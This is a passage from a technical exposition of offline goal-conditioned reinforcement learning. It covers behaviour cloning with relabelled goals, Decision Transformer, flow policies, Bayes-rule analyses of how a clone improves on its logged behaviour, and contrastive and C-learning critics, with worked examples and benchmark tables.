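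Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at a similar algorithm at the same time. They found that the command worked better as an advantage (how much more an action earned than was typical for that state) than as a return. They also multiplied the command into every layer of the network, because a network that only receives it as an input can learn to ignore it. They reported that their method still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning methods of the day.

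Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) made the idea popular with *Decision Transformer*. They trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict the next action from the desired return and the past states and actions. They reported that it matched or beat the leading model-free offline methods on Atari games, simulated robots and a task that involves finding a key.

A log without rewards contains no returns, so the command has to be a goal, which can replace the desired return in the transformer's input. A route of d steps earns 0.9ᵈ⁻¹ under the arrival reward, so asking for that return at goal g is the same as asking to be at g in d steps. Ghosh and colleagues' input h specifies this number of steps directly.

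These methods share GCBC's weaknesses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers, and *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that they fail when outcomes depend on chance.

### How much machinery imitation needs

By 2021 researchers disagreed about why some of these methods worked. Their explanations included newly collected data, extra weight on good actions and large transformers. The RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning) study tested how well plain imitation could perform without these features. Its policy was a network with two hidden layers that took as input the state joined with either the goal or the desired return.

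The table gives average scores on three groups of tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a bootstrapping method designed to keep its value estimates low.

| Method | Ant mazes | Kitchen tasks | Running robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning without a command | 16.7 | 51.5 | 39.6 |
| Cloning with a goal | 53.5 | 54.0 | not run |
| Cloning with a return | 25.6 | 1.0 | 54.7 |
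| Decision Transformer | 19.8 | not run | 57.0 |
| CQL, published scores | 50.6 | 48.2 | not comparable |
| CQL, rerun by Emmons and colleagues | 11.4 | 18.9 | 63.0 |

The two-layer clone rivalled far more complex methods in every group. The ant-maze result was the most surprising, because that benchmark was designed to require stitching. Such comparisons can depend heavily on the baseline. In the two CQL rows, the published score is more than four times the rerun score.

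GCBC has done less well in later benchmarks. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (Koirala and Fleming, 2025) lists scores for sixteen OGBench maze datasets, on which GCBC averaged 17.7. The five existing methods that train a critic averaged between 23.8 and 50.9.

The more lasting results of the RvS study concern the choices that any imitator has to make.

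**What to condition on.** On the kitchen tasks, the same network scored 54.0 when conditioned on a goal and 1.0 when conditioned on a return. Emmons and colleagues suspect that goals help because they contain spatial information. In the six rooms, a clone can use the fact that E is beside C, but a command such as "succeed" does not specify where to go. The goal-conditioned network also had an advantage because the experimenters knew which state earned the reward and supplied it as the goal.

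**Network size.** The best networks were larger than those common in reinforcement learning at the time. Emmons and colleagues say this is because one network has to represent a policy for every goal. Larger networks also overfit more easily. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the score on a small set of human kitchen demonstrations but lowered it on a hopping robot and in one of the ant mazes. Loss on held-out data, the obvious offline measure for choosing such settings, proved unreliable. On the kitchen tasks, settings with almost the same held-out loss differed in score by a factor of up to 1.4.

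On logs of the running robots moving at random, cloning conditioned on a return averaged 3.8, against 10.1 for CQL. Random movement never produces a fast run, so the logs contain no example of the outcome the user wants. Random logs had been good enough to teach door-opening, probably because 50 random steps often move a door, and each new angle is a goal the agent has reached. In a related test, the log mixed mediocre and expert walking. Requesting a score of 100 produced about 70, and requesting 110 produced about 105. The clone could reproduce either group of runs but nothing in between.

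### When several actions are right

The same state and goal often appear in the log with different actions. This may be because two routes around an obstacle are equally good, or because several people with different habits recorded the data. The agent may also have been heading somewhere else at the time and reached the relabelled goal only later. Finally, a goal that specifies only a position leaves open how the agent should arrive.

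Suppose a robot faces a pillar, and it steers 30 degrees left in half of the logged runs and 30 degrees right in the other half. A Gaussian policy has a single peak, and the imitation loss is lowest when that peak is at the average angle, which is straight ahead. If the policy outputs its most probable action, the robot drives into the pillar, although it never did so in the logged runs.

One remedy is to divide the actions into bins and predict a probability for each bin, which allows two peaks. In the RvS study, this matched or beat the Gaussian on all five goal-reaching tasks. Binning becomes impractical when the agent controls many joints at once, because ten bins for each of a humanoid robot's 21 joints give 10²¹ combinations.

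Diffusion and flow policies avoid the bins. They start from random noise and turn it into an action in small steps. To train a flow policy, as Koirala and Fleming set it out, a program draws a noise value z and a number τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the logged action a:

x = (1 − τ) × z + τ × a.

The network receives x, τ and the state, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action, by minimising the squared error. A goal-conditioned version adds the goal to the inputs. To act, the agent draws fresh noise and moves it in several short steps, each in the direction the network predicts.

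At the pillar, the first prediction is an average of left and right, as before. But as τ grows, the partly formed action comes to resemble one of the two, and the network's predictions point towards that one. Noise that starts on either side of centre ends at 30 degrees on that side. The policy therefore picks each route half the time and almost never picks the middle.

Diffusion policies learn to remove noise added to the logged actions, and they typically need tens to hundreds of steps to produce each action. Koirala and Fleming train a flow policy to produce each action in one step. They tested it on six manipulation tasks with human demonstrations and no goal input. On average, a diffusion policy with 100 steps succeeded in 88% of attempts and the one-step policy in 87%, compared with 68% for a recurrent network that outputs a mixture of Gaussians. On the most delicate task, hanging up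 a tool, the one-step policy succeeded in 64% of attempts and the diffusion policy in 87%.

The clearest gain for goal-reaching is in *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025). On OGBench's large point maze, where the agent is a dot that moves through corridors, replacing the Gaussian clone with a flow-based one raised success from 25% to 71%. Both clones received simplified goals, but these make little difference in a maze where the state is just a position. With whole-state goals, the Gaussian clone scores 29%. The flow clone did better on all five pairs of start and goal, raising success from 53% to 98% on the easiest and from 3% to 17% on the hardest. Its average was the best of nine methods, and the best method with a critic reached 48%.

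A likely reason is that the logged agent wandered the maze at random, so runs that passed through the same junction and later reached the same place often left the junction in different directions. The average of two such directions often points into a wall.

This was rarely the main obstacle on the other nine OGBench tasks in the same comparison. Replacing the Gaussian clone with the flow clone raised the score from 4% to 23% on a task with several household objects, from 3% to 17% on a task where a four-legged robot moves a ball, and from 7% to 18% on moving a single cube. Both clones scored 22% on the large ant maze, and their scores differed by at most three points on the remaining five tasks. Over all ten tasks, the flow clone averaged 17%, compared with 7% for the Gaussian clone and 54% for goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning. On a giant humanoid maze and two large button puzzles,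 with logs of about a billion steps, the flow clone never reached a goal.

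## How far imitation can improve on the log

A clone only copies logged actions, yet it usually reaches goals more often than the behaviour that produced the log. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, trained clones with and without a goal input on the same OGBench logs. Adding the goal input raised the success rate from 0% to 25% on the large point maze and from 13% to 25% on the medium ant maze. Both clones learned from the same data, so the gain comes from choosing which actions to copy for each goal, and Bayes' rule gives its size and limit.

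### What a perfect clone computes

Suppose the log is so large and the network so flexible that the clone's probabilities match the frequencies in the relabelled examples exactly. If β(a | s) is the behaviour policy, Bayes' rule gives

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × p(g | s, a) / p(g | s),

where p(g | s, a) is how often g turns up as the relabelled goal after action a in state s, and p(g | s) is the average of that frequency over the logged actions. Geometric offsets draw goals from the future-state density, which equals the Q-function for the arrival reward. Therefore

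π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a, g) / V(s, g),

where V(s, g) is the average of Q over the logged actions. An action whose Q-value is twice the average gets twice its logged probability, and an action that never leads to the goal gets none. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, use this derivation to connect imitation with reward maximisation. If the goals come from uniform offsets, the first formula still holds, but p(g | s, a) is no longer a discounted return.

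Take the building in which room F opens onto a long corridor to E, and suppose a single memoryless policy produced a very large log. In room A with goal E, "to B" has a Q-value of 0.45 and "to F" has 0.48. The log contains both moves equally often, so the clone chooses them with probabilities 0.48 and 0.52. In room B the Q-values are 0 for "to C" and 1 for "to E", so the clone always goes to E. From A, the logged behaviour has a return of 0.46, the clone 0.68 and the best policy 0.90. Almost all of the clone's gain comes from room B.

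The clone can never do worse than the behaviour policy it reweights. At any state, the average Q-value of its actions is

Σₐ π(a | s, g) × Q(s, a, g) = E[Q²] / E[Q],

where E averages over the logged actions. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this is at least E[Q], the value of the logged behaviour. The same holds at every state, and the gains carry through to the whole run.

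### Averaging, then improving

The comparison so far has been with a behaviour policy that ignores the goal, but many logs come from people or programs pursuing goals of their own. Let β(a | s, g) be the policy they followed when pursuing the goal g. Eysenbach and colleagues show that cloning then amounts to two steps.

1. Averaging: combine the policies for all goals into one, β(a | s). Each policy's weight in state s is the probability that an agent found there was pursuing that policy's goal.
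2. Improvement: multiply β(a | s) by Q(s, a, g) / V(s, g), as above.

The improvement step always helps, but the averaging step can lower returns by more than the improvement step raises them. In one example with one state, a one-dimensional action and two equally likely goals, each goal starts with its own policy. Averaging merges the two policies into one, and reweighting then produces a separate policy for each goal again. These new policies earn returns about 13% lower than the originals.

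In a simpler case, a room has two levers and two doors. The left lever opens the left door two times in three and the right door otherwise, and the right lever does the reverse. Two people produce the log, one who wants the left door and one who wants the right, and each pulls the matching lever 90% of the time. These are the results for the left door.

| Policy | Chance of pulling the left lever | Chance of opening the left door |
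|---|---|---|
| The person who wanted the left door | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Both people averaged | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The clone, asked for the left door | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The clone is 12% worse than the person it could have copied. Averaging lost the information that one person already knew which lever to pull, and the levers' success rates (two in three and one in three) recover only part of that information.

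More data would not change the numbers in the table, because they are calculated from exact probabilities. A larger network would not help either, since the clone in the table already minimises the training loss. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a small navigation task with two goals, one of which the agent pursued nine times as often as the other. They computed every update exactly, which removed sampling and network error. Cloning still failed to learn a good policy for the rarer goal, because the averaged behaviour was weighted towards the common one.

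Collecting new data with the clone and repeating the procedure can make the policy worse. In another of their examples, only action 1 can achieve goal 1, while goal 3 succeeds 30% of the time with action 1 and 40% of the time with action 3. If the policy pursues only these two goals, equally often, and at first always takes action 3 for goal 3, its attempts at goal 1 still use action 1, and some of them reach goal 3 by chance. After one round of imitation, the policy therefore takes action 1 in 43% of its attempts at goal 3, which adds more examples of action 1 to the next log. Its success rate at goal 3 falls from 40% to 36%, 33% and 32% over the first three rounds, and approaches 30%.

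### When averaging does no harm

Averaging helps when all the goals call for similar actions, because it pools more examples of the same behaviour. If people pursuing different goals never visit the same states, there is nothing to average. Eysenbach and colleagues expect averaging to do harm when the goals share states but need different actions, which is more likely with varied starting points, many goals and random outcomes.

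The example with rooms A to F meets the conditions for averaging to do harm, since trips to C and trips to E both pass through B and then need different moves. But the wrong move from B never leads to the goal, so reweighting removes it completely and the cloned policy is perfect there. Averaging does lasting harm only where a worse action also reaches the goal some of the time.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible result for repeated cloning. It studies policies that also receive the number of steps remaining, in finite worlds with unlimited data. If each action has only one possible outcome, repeated cloning converges to the best policy. If outcomes are nearly certain, it comes close to the best policy under some extra conditions, or if each round mixes in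 a little random action. In worlds with more randomness, a tiny change in the probabilities can change the result abruptly.

An agent that cares about a single goal can avoid averaging by pursuing only that goal whenever it collects data. With exact updates, repeated cloning then converges to the best policy for that goal. An offline learner can't do this because its data has already been collected.

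### Undoing the average

Eysenbach and colleagues modify cloning so that each goal's policy improves from its own starting point.

1. Train the usual clone π(a | s, g) on relabelled examples.
2. Train a second clone, π_N(a | s), on the same actions without the goal.
3. To act, draw several candidate actions from β(a | s, g), the policy that was already pursuing the goal.
4. Weight each candidate by π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s), and pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

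By Bayes' rule, the ratio in step 4 is the Q-value divided by V(s, g), which is the same for every action. The two clones together can therefore serve as a critic, although neither was trained as one. In the room with the levers, the left lever's weight is twice the right lever's. When the data come from the person who pulled the left lever 90% of the time, the new policy pulls it 95% of the time and opens the left door with probability 0.65. Further rounds bring this probability closer to 0.67, the best possible value.

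The Q-values in the ratio describe the averaged behaviour, so experience from one goal can mislead the policy for another. For the guarantee to hold, the method must therefore relabel a run with a new goal only if the policies for the old and new goals would have produced that run with nearly equal probability, within a tolerance ε. If states, actions and goals are finite and both clones are perfect, repeated rounds end within 2γε / (1 − γ)² of the best return. This bound is weak because returns lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 180ε and is informative only when ε is below about 0.006. At that tolerance, hardly any experience could be relabelled with a new goal. In their main experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues relabelled everything without this check, so the guarantee does not cover the method they tested.

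They compared it with GCSL, the iterated cloning algorithm, on the benchmark tasks that came with GCSL. These are the median improvements.

| Setting | Improvement over GCSL |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | 3% |
| A log in which a trained policy took its preferred action only 5% of the time | 149% |
| Goals drawn from a narrow part of the usual range | 62% |

The original tasks have nearly uniform data, which Eysenbach and colleagues suggest made them accidentally easy for cloning. The second row is closest to an offline learner's situation. An ordinary clone weights each Q-value by how often the action appears in the log, so it rarely chooses a good action that is rare there. Dividing by π_N removes this weighting.

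The full method also needs a record of which goal each run was pursuing. Without it, the only available starting policy is the averaged one, β(a | s), and multiplying that by the ratio π(a | s, g) / β(a | s) gives back the ordinary clone. An agent could still use the ratio alone and choose the action where it is highest. This would be acting greedily on the Q-values of the logged behaviour, as a policy trained with a critic does.

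Eysenbach and colleagues also asked whether a learner should relabel every run as a success at something. On a row of cells with the tasks "go left" and "go right", they compared counting every cell on the correct side as a success with counting only the outermost cells and discarding the other runs. The stricter rule gave better policies when data were plentiful and worse ones when data were scarce.

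### The optimisation problem behind the clone

The inequality E[Q²] / E[Q] ≥ E[Q] guarantees an improvement without giving its size. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left leaves the variance of Q divided by its average. As a fraction of the original value, the improvement is therefore

I(s) = Var[Q] / E[Q]²,

the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the Q-values to their mean. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this quantity action-influence. It measures how much the behaviour policy's random choice of action affects the chance of success. It is zero if the log always contains the same action in a given state, and also if all the logged actions succeed equally often.

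Russo's setting has one behaviour policy and one success event, and the clone imitates the runs in which that event happened. For goal-reaching, the event can be that the agent is at g when the episode stops at a random time, and Q is the probability of this event.

He proves that three quantities are equal at every state:

- the relative improvement, which is the average advantage of the clone's actions divided by V(s), where an action's advantage is its Q-value minus V(s);
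- the size of the policy change, measured by the chi-squared divergence, Σₐ (π(a | s) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s);
- the action-influence I(s).

In his example, an agent chooses between two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each half the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a clone of the successful pulls chooses the first arm with probability 0.495 and the second with 0.505, which raises the success rate to 0.50005. The relative improvement (0.00005 / 0.5), the policy change (2 × 0.005² / 0.5) and the action-influence ((0.005 / 0.5)²) all equal 0.0001. Always pulling the better arm would succeed with probability 0.505, so the clone gains 1% of the possible improvement. With enough data, an agent could find the better arm by comparing success rates, but cloning copies both arms in proportion to their successes, which are almost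 equal.

Russo then identifies the optimisation problem that the clone solves. A trust-region method looks for the largest improvement that it can get without moving too far from the current policy. The clone is the exact solution of

maximise Σₛ d(s) × Σₐ π(a | s) × A(s, a)

subject to Σₛ d⁺(s) × χ²(s) ≤ Σₛ d⁺(s) × I(s).

Here A(s, a) is the advantage, d(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the behaviour policy, d⁺(s) is the same number for successful runs only, and χ²(s) is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the behaviour policy. The objective estimates the gain in success rate on the assumption that the new policy visits the same states as the behaviour policy.

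The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any policy, the relative gain at a state is the average, over logged actions, of (π/β − 1) × (A/V), which the inequality bounds by the square root of χ²(s) × I(s). With the total change capped, the gain is largest when π/β − 1 equals A/V for every action. Since 1 + A/V = Q/V, this gives π = β × Q / V, the formula for the clone.

An engineer usually sets the limit in a trust-region method, but here the log determines it, and the chi-squared measure makes it strict about rare actions. Suppose an action makes up 1% of the logged choices and always succeeds, while the common action succeeds 10% of the time. The clone takes the better action in only 9% of attempts. TRPO and PPO limit the KL divergence instead. With the form of KL that penalises unfamiliar actions, a limit of 1 would let an action that appears once in a million choices rise to a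 probability of nearly 10%, while a chi-squared limit of 1 would let it rise to only 0.1%. The chi-squared limit does allow actions to be dropped, so the clone can settle on a single action if the log contains that action often enough.

Imitation can also start in the same direction as reward maximisation. REINFORCE, a basic reward-maximising algorithm, adjusts a policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. Russo shows that if training starts from a copy of the behaviour policy, the first gradient step on the imitation loss is in exactly this direction. After that, REINFORCE needs new runs from the updated policy, while the imitator keeps training on the same log and moves towards the clone.

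### The same clone against two yardsticks

Russo concludes that exact imitation of successes cannot reduce performance, while Eysenbach and colleagues give an example in which it does. The results are compatible because Russo compares the clone with the pooled behaviour for one success event, while Eysenbach and colleagues compare it with separate policies that were already pursuing their own goals. Both results hold in the lever room. The clone opens the left door with probability 0.56, which is 11% better than the pooled behaviour's 0.50 and 12% worse than the 0.63 of the person who wanted that door. The 11% improvement equals the action-influence for the left door, (1/3)² = 0.11, as Russo's identity implies.

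The relevant comparison depends on the log. If a robot moved at random or someone played with it aimlessly, nobody was pursuing the relabelled goals, so the pooled behaviour is the natural baseline. If the log comes from skilled people doing different jobs in the same workspace, a user could reasonably expect the clone to match each of them at their own job, but neither result guarantees this.

Mixed logs also fit poorly with Russo's assumption of a single memoryless behaviour policy. He notes that when several policies produced the runs, the state has to include everything that has happened so far. This applies when two people each follow a fixed route through room B. The theorem then covers a clone that receives the whole run so far as input, such as a transformer, but not one that receives only the current room.

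The same difference explains why results on repeated cloning conflict. With one success event, every round of exact cloning improves the policy or leaves it unchanged, whereas with several goals each round averages the policies again. Russo leaves open how quickly the single-event version converges and whether it can stall because it never tries actions that the policy has stopped taking. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies the convergence question.

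### A check that needs no new trials

Normally, the only way to find out whether a clone improves on the log is to run it. Russo's identity offers an easier estimate, which an engineer could use for goal-reaching, because the size of the policy change depends only on the clone and the policy that produced the log.

1. Keep some runs out of training, and relabel them in the usual way.
2. Train one clone with the goal as input and one without it.
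3. At each held-out state and goal, compute Σₐ (π(a | s, g) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s), using both clones' full probabilities.

A result of 0.2 at some state means that a perfect clone's chance of success from there is at least 1.2 times the logged behaviour's. To estimate the gain over a whole task, the engineer adds up the results along each successful run and averages the totals. If actions are continuous, the sum over actions becomes an integral. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means m apart, the result is exp(m²/σ²) − 1.

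In the building with the corridor, the result for goal E is 0.0009 in room A and 1 in room B, and 48% of successful runs from A pass through B. The estimated gain is therefore 0.0009 + 0.48 × 1, or about 49%. The true gain is 47%, from 0.46 to 0.68. The estimate is slightly too high because the clone goes to B a little less often than the logged behaviour did.

The check can give a small result even when the log could support a better policy. The result for room A is almost zero, yet always going to B and then to E would nearly double the return from A. The check cannot detect gains that depend on acting better later, because the Q-values include the log's wrong turnings at B.

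A large result can mislead too, because the identity holds only for perfect clones. A network that has memorised its examples moves far from the logged behaviour without improving, which is one reason to use held-out runs. Russo shows that, in a world without randomness, a clone whose total loss over a run exceeds the minimum by Δ has a success rate within √(Δ/2) of the perfect clone's. For this bound to guarantee a gap of at most ten percentage points over 1,000 steps, the excess loss must average no more than 0.00002 per step. The bound is looser when outcomes are random, because some logged successes were due to luck. Russo has not tested the check on large trained models, and lists this as an open problem.

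### Exaggerating the effect of the goal

If the clone is too cautious, an obvious remedy is to push it further in the direction it has already moved. Piché, Pardinas and colleagues (2022), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning*, describe a whole family of imitation methods as estimating a probability density and then tilting it towards good outcomes. Frans and colleagues make the amount of tilt adjustable. They replace the clone's formula with

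π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) × Q(s, a, g)ʷ,

where w = 0 gives the clone without a goal, w = 1 gives GCBC, and larger values favour the better actions more strongly.

The method trains a flow policy and no critic. It hides the goal in a tenth of the training examples, so one network learns to act both with and without it. At each step in turning noise into an action, the network predicts a direction v₀ without the goal and a direction v₁ with it. The action then moves along (1 − w) × v₀ + w × v₁. With w = 3, this direction is three times as far from v₀ as v₁, which GCBC would follow. The user can change w after training.

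With w fixed at 3, the average score on 17 OGBench tasks was 24%, up from 19% for the flow version of GCBC. On seven tasks with camera images, the average rose from 10% to 17%. The largest gains were on the giant point maze, from 4% to 30%, and on the image-based task of moving a single cube, from 13% to 37%. Scores fell slightly on a few tasks, such as a point maze with random teleporters, where the score dropped from 46% to 41%. Neither method solved the larger of two button puzzles.

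If the Q-values and sampling are exact, the theory guarantees that any positive w improves on the behaviour policy, but not that w = 3 beats w = 1. For the two nearly equal arms, w = 3 closes about 3% of the gap to the best choice, compared with 1% for the ordinary clone. But in room A of the building with the corridor, the logged behaviour's Q-values are higher for the long way round, through the corridor. Raising w to 3 makes the agent take the corridor more often and lowers its return from 0.683 to 0.670. With a very large w it always takes the corridor, and the return falls to 0.48, barely above the logged behaviour's 0.46.

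## Estimating which states an action leads to

Two cloned policies, one with the goal as input and one without, can together score an action by how much more often than usual the goal followed it. A learner can also estimate this score directly, without cloning. This requires the future-state density p(g | s, a) for each logged action, and relabelling with geometric offsets already supplies samples from that density. Estimating the density from these samples is hard when a state is a camera image or a list of 28 numbers, because the estimate has to integrate to one over all possible states.

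### A classifier in place of a density

In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues replace density estimation with an easier classification problem. Given a state, an action and another state g, a classifier predicts whether g came after the action or was drawn at random from the log.

The positive examples are relabelled steps, in which g lies a geometrically distributed number of steps ahead in the same run. In the negative examples, g is a random state from the log. Write p(g) for the background rate, which is how often a random draw gives g. The classifier outputs a number C between 0 and 1, and its loss is −log C on a positive example and −log(1 − C) on a negative one. With equal numbers of each, the expected loss at one combination of s, a and g is proportional to

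−p(g | s, a) × log C − p(g) × log(1 − C).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

C = p(g | s, a) / (p(g | s, a) + p(g)), so C / (1 − C) = p(g | s, a) / p(g).

The classifier's odds equal the density ratio, and multiplying them by the background rate gives the density.

Suppose each recording in the six-room log lasts 20 states, with the agent staying in its last room until the recording ends. The agent then spends 18 states of run 2 in E, out of 60 states in the whole log, so the background rate of E is 0.3. After the move "to E" in room B, the agent is in E at every later step, so the density of E is 1.0. The ideal classifier outputs 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.3) = 0.77. The corresponding odds are 1.0 / 0.3 = 3.33, and multiplying them by the background rate of 0.3 recovers the density of 1.0.

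An agent that wants to reach E doesn't need to multiply by p(E) at the end. Because p(E) is the same for every action, the action with the highest odds, p(E | s, a) / p(E), also has the highest density. The background rate matters only when comparing goals. After "to B" in room A, run 1 gives a density of 0.1 for B and 0.9 for C, but B makes up only 2 of the 60 logged states. The odds are 3 for both goals, so the classifier outputs 0.75 for both, although the agent is nine times as likely to be in C.

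We can also use the odds to test a trained classifier. For any state and action, the odds averaged over random states from the log should be 1, because the background rate cancels and leaves a density that integrates to one.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Contrastive reinforcement learning builds this classifier from two networks, called encoders. The first, φ, turns a state and an action into a vector, and the second, ψ, turns a goal into a vector of the same length. The score f(s, a, g) is the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

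1. Draw a batch of logged steps and relabel each with a later state from its own run.
2. Encode every state and action with φ, and every goal with ψ.
3. Compute the score of every action with every goal in the batch. A goal that belongs to the same step is a positive example, and a goal that belongs to any other step is a negative one.
4. Adjust both encoders to lower the loss.

For one positive goal g⁺ and one negative goal g⁻, the loss is

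−log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) − log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))), where σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ).

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, so σ(f) plays the part of C, and the best possible score is the logarithm of the odds:

f*(s, a, g) = log( p(g | s, a) / p(g) ) = log( Q(s, a, g) / p(g) ).

For "to E" in room B with goal E, the score is log 3.33, or 1.20. The score is therefore a Q-function for the arrival reward, apart from a logarithm and a background rate, which don't change how actions rank for a given goal.

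With two encoders, negative examples take very little extra computation. A batch of 256 steps needs 256 passes through each encoder and yields 65,536 scores, of which 65,280 are for negative examples. A single network that took the state, action and goal together would need a separate pass for each score. If every score has equal weight in the loss, the negatives outnumber the positives by 255 to 1, which lowers all the optimal scores by log 255, or about 5.5, but again leaves the ranking unchanged.

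Many later implementations use a multiple-choice version of the loss, called InfoNCE, in which the critic has to pick the true goal of each action from all the goals in the batch:

−log( exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σ exp f(s, a, g) ), where the sum runs over the goals in the batch.

In this version, adding the same number to all of one action's scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which of two actions is better for a goal. The yes-or-no version doesn't have this problem, and training the critic to also pick the true action for each goal removes it here.

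The critic describes only the pooled behaviour in the log, so using it to choose actions amounts to one round of policy improvement. Eysenbach and colleagues prove this for a finite set of states and a perfect critic, provided the learner filters relabelled runs much as the two-clone method must. They found in experiments that this filter could lower performance, so they left it out.

Most of those experiments were online, meaning that the agent collected its own data as it learned. Robot arms pushed and moved objects, and a four-legged robot walked through a small maze. The contrastive method was the only one to solve the hardest arm task, moving an object from one bin to another. With camera images as input, it succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts, but the three methods it was compared with made no progress.

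The paper's offline test used the same ant-maze logs as the RvS study of cloning. The policy maximised the critic's score while staying close to the logged actions. The table shows the average score across each maze's two logs. IQL stands for implicit Q-learning.

| Maze | GCBC | Contrastive, 2 critics | Contrastive, 5 critics | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 63 | 79 | 79 | 75 |
| Medium | 63 | 72 | 72 | 71 |
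| Large | 35 | 45 | 51 | 44 |

The gain over cloning is between 9 and 16 points throughout. The comparison with IQL is less direct because the IQL scores come from another paper and IQL was run without relabeling goals. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the gain from using five critics means larger capacity may matter more than bootstrapping. But the policy was trained on the lowest of the critics' scores, so adding critics also makes the estimate more conservative, and either effect could explain the gain.

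### The bootstrapped form of C-learning

C-learning has two forms. The Monte Carlo form is the classifier described above, with one network that takes the state, action and goal as input. The bootstrapped form learns from single logged steps, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and it can estimate which states any policy will reach.

It starts from the Bellman equation, which makes the density a mixture of the next state and the future of s′ and a′, where a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. To draw a positive example from this mixture, a program would take the next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a state from that future. The log may contain no run in which the policy's own action a′ followed s′. C-learning therefore takes a random state g from the log and counts it as a positive example w times, where w = p(g | s′, a′) / p(g). This weight is a density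 ratio, so the classifier can supply it from its own odds at the next step:

w = C(s′, a′, g) / (1 − C(s′, a′, g)).

The full loss for one logged step and one random state g is

−(1 − γ) × log C(s, a, s′) − log(1 − C(s, a, g)) − γ × w × log C(s, a, g).

The first term labels the next state as positive, because it followed the action. The second labels the random state as negative, as in the Monte Carlo form. The third labels the same random state as positive, with a weight w that grows with the chance of reaching it from the next state s′. Each update holds w fixed, so the network adjusts its estimate at s to match the one at s′ and not the reverse.

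At the minimum, the odds are the total weight of the positive labels divided by that of the negative ones:

odds(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) × P(s′ = g) / p(g) + γ × E[ w ].

This is the Bellman equation for the arrival reward with both sides divided by the background rate. The learner never computes a reward, a transition probability or p(g). Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the procedure converges when there are finitely many states and actions.

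### The six-room log, counted and bootstrapped

Suppose the agent is in room A and its goal is E. Counting within runs gives E a density of 0 after both moves, because no run goes from A to E. In a Monte Carlo classifier's training data, E appears with these moves only as a negative example, so training pushes the output towards 0 for both. If a real network gives one move a higher output, the difference comes from how the network generalises.

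Bootstrapping over the logged actions at B gives "to B" a density of 0.45, as before, and the same density can be computed from the classifier's odds. These are the classifier's values for goal E.

| Room and action | Odds | Classifier output | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, to E | 3.33 | 0.77 | 1 |
| A, to B | 0.9 × (0 + 3.33) / 2 = 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| A, to F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

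The first term of the loss contributes nothing in room A, because neither action leads straight to E. The 0.45 comes entirely from the third term, which passes information from run 2 back to a step of run 1.

This works only if the program draws the next action from a policy. If it used the action that came next in the same run, the step "A, to B" would always be followed by "to C", and the estimate would be 0 again. To get 0.45, a learner must first train a policy to imitate the logged actions, or draw next actions from other steps that start in the same state. The complete C-learning algorithm draws them from a policy for reaching g. In room B, that policy always turns towards E, which raises the density for "to B" to 0.9.

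### How accurate the bootstrapped estimates are

*C-Learning* compares its estimates with those of Q-learning on relabelled goals, in a small continuous grid world where the true densities are known. When the data came from the policy under evaluation, Q-learning's error was more than three times that of either the Monte Carlo or the bootstrapped form of C-learning. When the data came from a different policy, the bootstrapped form's error was 14% lower than Q-learning's and also lower than the Monte Carlo form's. The densities from Monte Carlo C-learning added up to one, as they should, while Q-learning's consistently added up to less.

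Q-learning with relabelling needs a mixture of next states and random states as goals, and practitioners had been tuning the proportions by hand. For its weights to match C-learning's, the share of random goals should be about (1 + γ)/2, or 95% at γ = 0.9. In the grid world, Q-learning did best close to this share, and with a badly chosen share it did worse than predicting that every state is equally likely. The formula assumes that goals are only next states or random states, so it does not apply to OGBench's mixture, half of which is geometric goals.

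In a second experiment, the classifier predicted the average future state of simulated walking robots from a fixed dataset. A conventional model that predicts one step at a time was accurate over short horizons, but its errors accumulated as γ rose, while both forms of C-learning stayed accurate.

Eysenbach and colleagues later compared the bootstrapped and Monte Carlo classifiers on online control tasks. C-learning beat the plain contrastive method on three tasks and lost on others, and a loss that combined the two was consistently among the best. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) also trained agents online, on a grid where the agents carry boxes to targets. Bootstrapped critics generalised slightly better than Monte Carlo ones, but the performance gap between small and large critics was much wider.

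### Successor measures

A successor measure is the same distribution over future states, in a form that gives a probability to any set of states. It extends Dayan's table of discounted visits to continuous states, and Blier, Tallec and Ollivier's successor states are of this kind. In practice a network learns the ratio to the background, m(s, a, g) = p(g | s, a) / p(g), by minimising a squared error:

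(m(s, a, g) − γ × m(s′, a′, g))² − 2 × (1 − γ) × m(s, a, s′),

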